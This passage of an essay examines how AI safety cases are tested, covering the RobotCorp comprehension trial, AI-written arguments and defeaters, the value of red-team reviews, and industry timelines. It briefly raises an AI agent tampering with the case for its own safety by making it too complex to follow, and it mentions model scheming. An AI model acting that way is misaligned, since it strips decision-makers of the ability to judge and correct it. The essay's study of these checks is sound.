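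In some of the more demanding tests, the person deciding whether to approve a system might have to defend its safety case without help from AI, or respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical error. She would also list what she doesn't understand and mark which items her decision depends on. She can leave the other items alone, but for each marked one she must learn about it, explain why she is right to trust someone else's understanding, or not approve the system. Even a vague feeling of unease is reason enough to recheck the safety case for something its authors have played down.

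A team of four, supported by a leader and the method's inventor, tried this over 12 weeks. They role-played an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The team designed the tests, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether passing would show that a chief executive understands the argument. Writing the tests did lead team members to admit gaps in their own understanding of the argument, even though they had helped build it, much as people find gaps when they try to explain how a zip works.

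The trial also exposed weaknesses in the argument. The top claim of RobotCorp's safety case includes a target of one in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues record in their table of defeaters that this figure has "no derivation", and that nobody has assessed how confident to be in the claim. Because the target is so precise, most readers would assume it had a basis. An executive who had to explain it in her own words would quickly discover the missing derivation.

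RobotCorp's safety case had also kept DeepMind's inability argument as extra support, although the team considered it flawed. The team noticed the inconsistency and planned to remove the argument. This is a small example of how detail accumulates, since a weak extra argument seems harmless and someone has to decide to delete it. The most useful result may have been that the team gave up on approving the coding agent and instead considered whether RobotCorp should invest in better safeguards and gather more evidence.

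The method could still mislead people. It ends with the decision-maker signing a statement that her understanding is sufficient, and an adviser could coach her through the tests as lawyers coach witnesses. She will also have to trust others about most of the technical work. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and they don't know how she could show that her trust is justified. If each person assumes that the next one down has checked, there may be four signatures even though only one person, or no one, understands the argument.

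### When AI writes the argument

These proposals become more urgent as detailed safety arguments become easier to produce. By 2024, researchers were using language models to draft safety cases and to look for defeaters in them, as *SmartGSN* (2024) describes. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written documents can look coherent without any person understanding the system. When people wrote these documents themselves, a team could hardly produce 300 pages about an aircraft without some members learning how it worked.

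The length of a safety case used to be a weak sign of the effort behind it. Suppose careful developers wrote long safety cases 80% of the time and careless developers did so 20% of the time. An assessor who thought the two kinds of developer were equally common should have been 80% confident that the author of a long safety case was careful. If AI now lets careless developers write long ones 80% of the time too, length no longer distinguishes the two, and she should be only 50% confident. If she keeps judging by length out of habit, she will be overconfident.

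AI can also attack arguments with little human effort. In early tests on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that language models could identify both defeaters that experts already knew about and reasonable ones that nobody had foreseen. Today's models are far more capable and would presumably do better. The main difficulty is deciding which defeaters matter.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, show how hard that is. They compared the scores that two safety experts had given to AI-written doubts. For a car's cruise control, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 explanations of why a doubt mattered, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, about 57% agreement would be expected by chance. They agreed more, though only moderately, about which part of the argument a doubt concerned.

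Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, and it matched the human scores well, with an average of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it learned from the doubts on which the experts agreed, so it can imitate them where the answer was fairly clear, and nobody knows whether it is right where they disagreed. A company could easily assume the program's scores are correct because they are consistent.

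A better test would use safety cases with planted flaws. Researchers could give the same cases to AI models and human reviewers, then count the flaws each found and the false alarms each raised. Some of the cases should contain long, polished arguments, because the AI judges in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment flagged only half as many of the bad forecasts when they also read explanations. An AI reviewer's approval deserves little weight until someone publishes such results for current models, but any specific flaw it points out is worth checking.

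Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI agent working inside a company could interfere with the case for its own safety, for instance by making the argument too complicated for the decision-maker to follow. They treat this as one of the risks that RobotCorp's safety case has to cover. At the least, a developer shouldn't let a model write or review the argument for its own release without someone else checking the work.

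### What surviving an attack is worth

Every one of these methods gives the developer something new to say, namely that critics attacked the argument and it survived. How much this should reassure an assessor depends on how good the critics were. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety argument contains a serious flaw, and a red team finds nothing. If the team would have found such a flaw 60% of the time, her doubt should fall to

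(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

If the red team would have found the flaw only 10% of the time, her doubt should fall only to 28%. The team's report would read "no serious flaws" in both cases, so she can't tell from it how much her doubt should fall. Planted flaws would help here as well. A regulator could add ten mistakes to the version that the red team receives, and trust a team that found eight of them much more than one that found two. Real flaws may be harder to spot than invented ones, so even a good score would somewhat overstate the team's ability to find them.

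A favourable review is even less reassuring if the developer can choose which reviews to publish. Suppose it hires three independent teams, each with a 60% chance of finding the flaw if there is one, and publishes only a favourable review. The chance that at least one team misses an existing flaw is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the published review should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 30% to about 25%. Developers could deal with this by announcing every review before it starts, as Anthropic let METR do in the spring of 2026.

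Choosing what the critics see has a similar effect, because a red team can't object to a test result it has never heard of. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues used in 2025, if nobody can settle a doubt about a claim, that claim stays unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. A developer that withheld the document needed to settle the doubt would then be unable to rely on the claim. But a company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case can ignore this rule, so the rule would have much more force if a regulator applied it.

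### Time and competition

Reviews are slow. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system took about 92 working days. After 12 weeks, RobotCorp's safety case was still too immature for the team to say how confident anyone should be in it. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, but a company that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait even that long.

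Some of the work carries over from one model to the next. If the critics have shown that M's hacking exercises are unrealistic, they needn't show it again for M's successor and can concentrate on what has changed. Clymer and colleagues would also turn parts of a well-tested argument into fixed rules. One of their examples is Anthropic's commitment to take specific measures to secure a model once it can survive and copy itself on the internet. Checking whether a company has followed a rule is much faster than reading an argument. But a company can obey a rule after the reason for it has disappeared, which is the problem safety cases were supposed to solve. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the argument behind each rule written down.

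A deeper objection is that companies may not produce safety cases worth red-teaming. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who prefers risk reports, puts the chance below 20% that companies will write convincing safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts, if they build it within about four years. By "convincing" he means something like showing that a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, over its whole lifetime, is below 0.25%. The company would have to protect its models from the most capable governments' hackers, which few people expect it to manage in time. It would also have to rule out scheming. Greenblatt can imagine very favourable evidence bringing the probability of scheming down to 3%, but the company would then need further evidence to reduce the risk by another factor of twelve.

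He also doesn't expect a company to stop if it fails. A company that paused for long would lose its place among the leading developers, and he thinks the more responsible companies probably shouldn't pause alone, because they can use their own models to reduce the danger from everyone else's. These are one person's estimates, and they depend on his short timetable and his view that scheming is fairly likely. He says government action or an agreement between companies could change the situation, but he doesn't expect either to go far enough in time.

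If Greenblatt is right, a red team that only tells a company to fix its safety case will achieve little, because the company will release the model anyway. He sees more value in work that produces clear evidence of danger or shows which safeguards work best. A countercase could supply such evidence, and writing one wouldn't require the company to write a safety case first.
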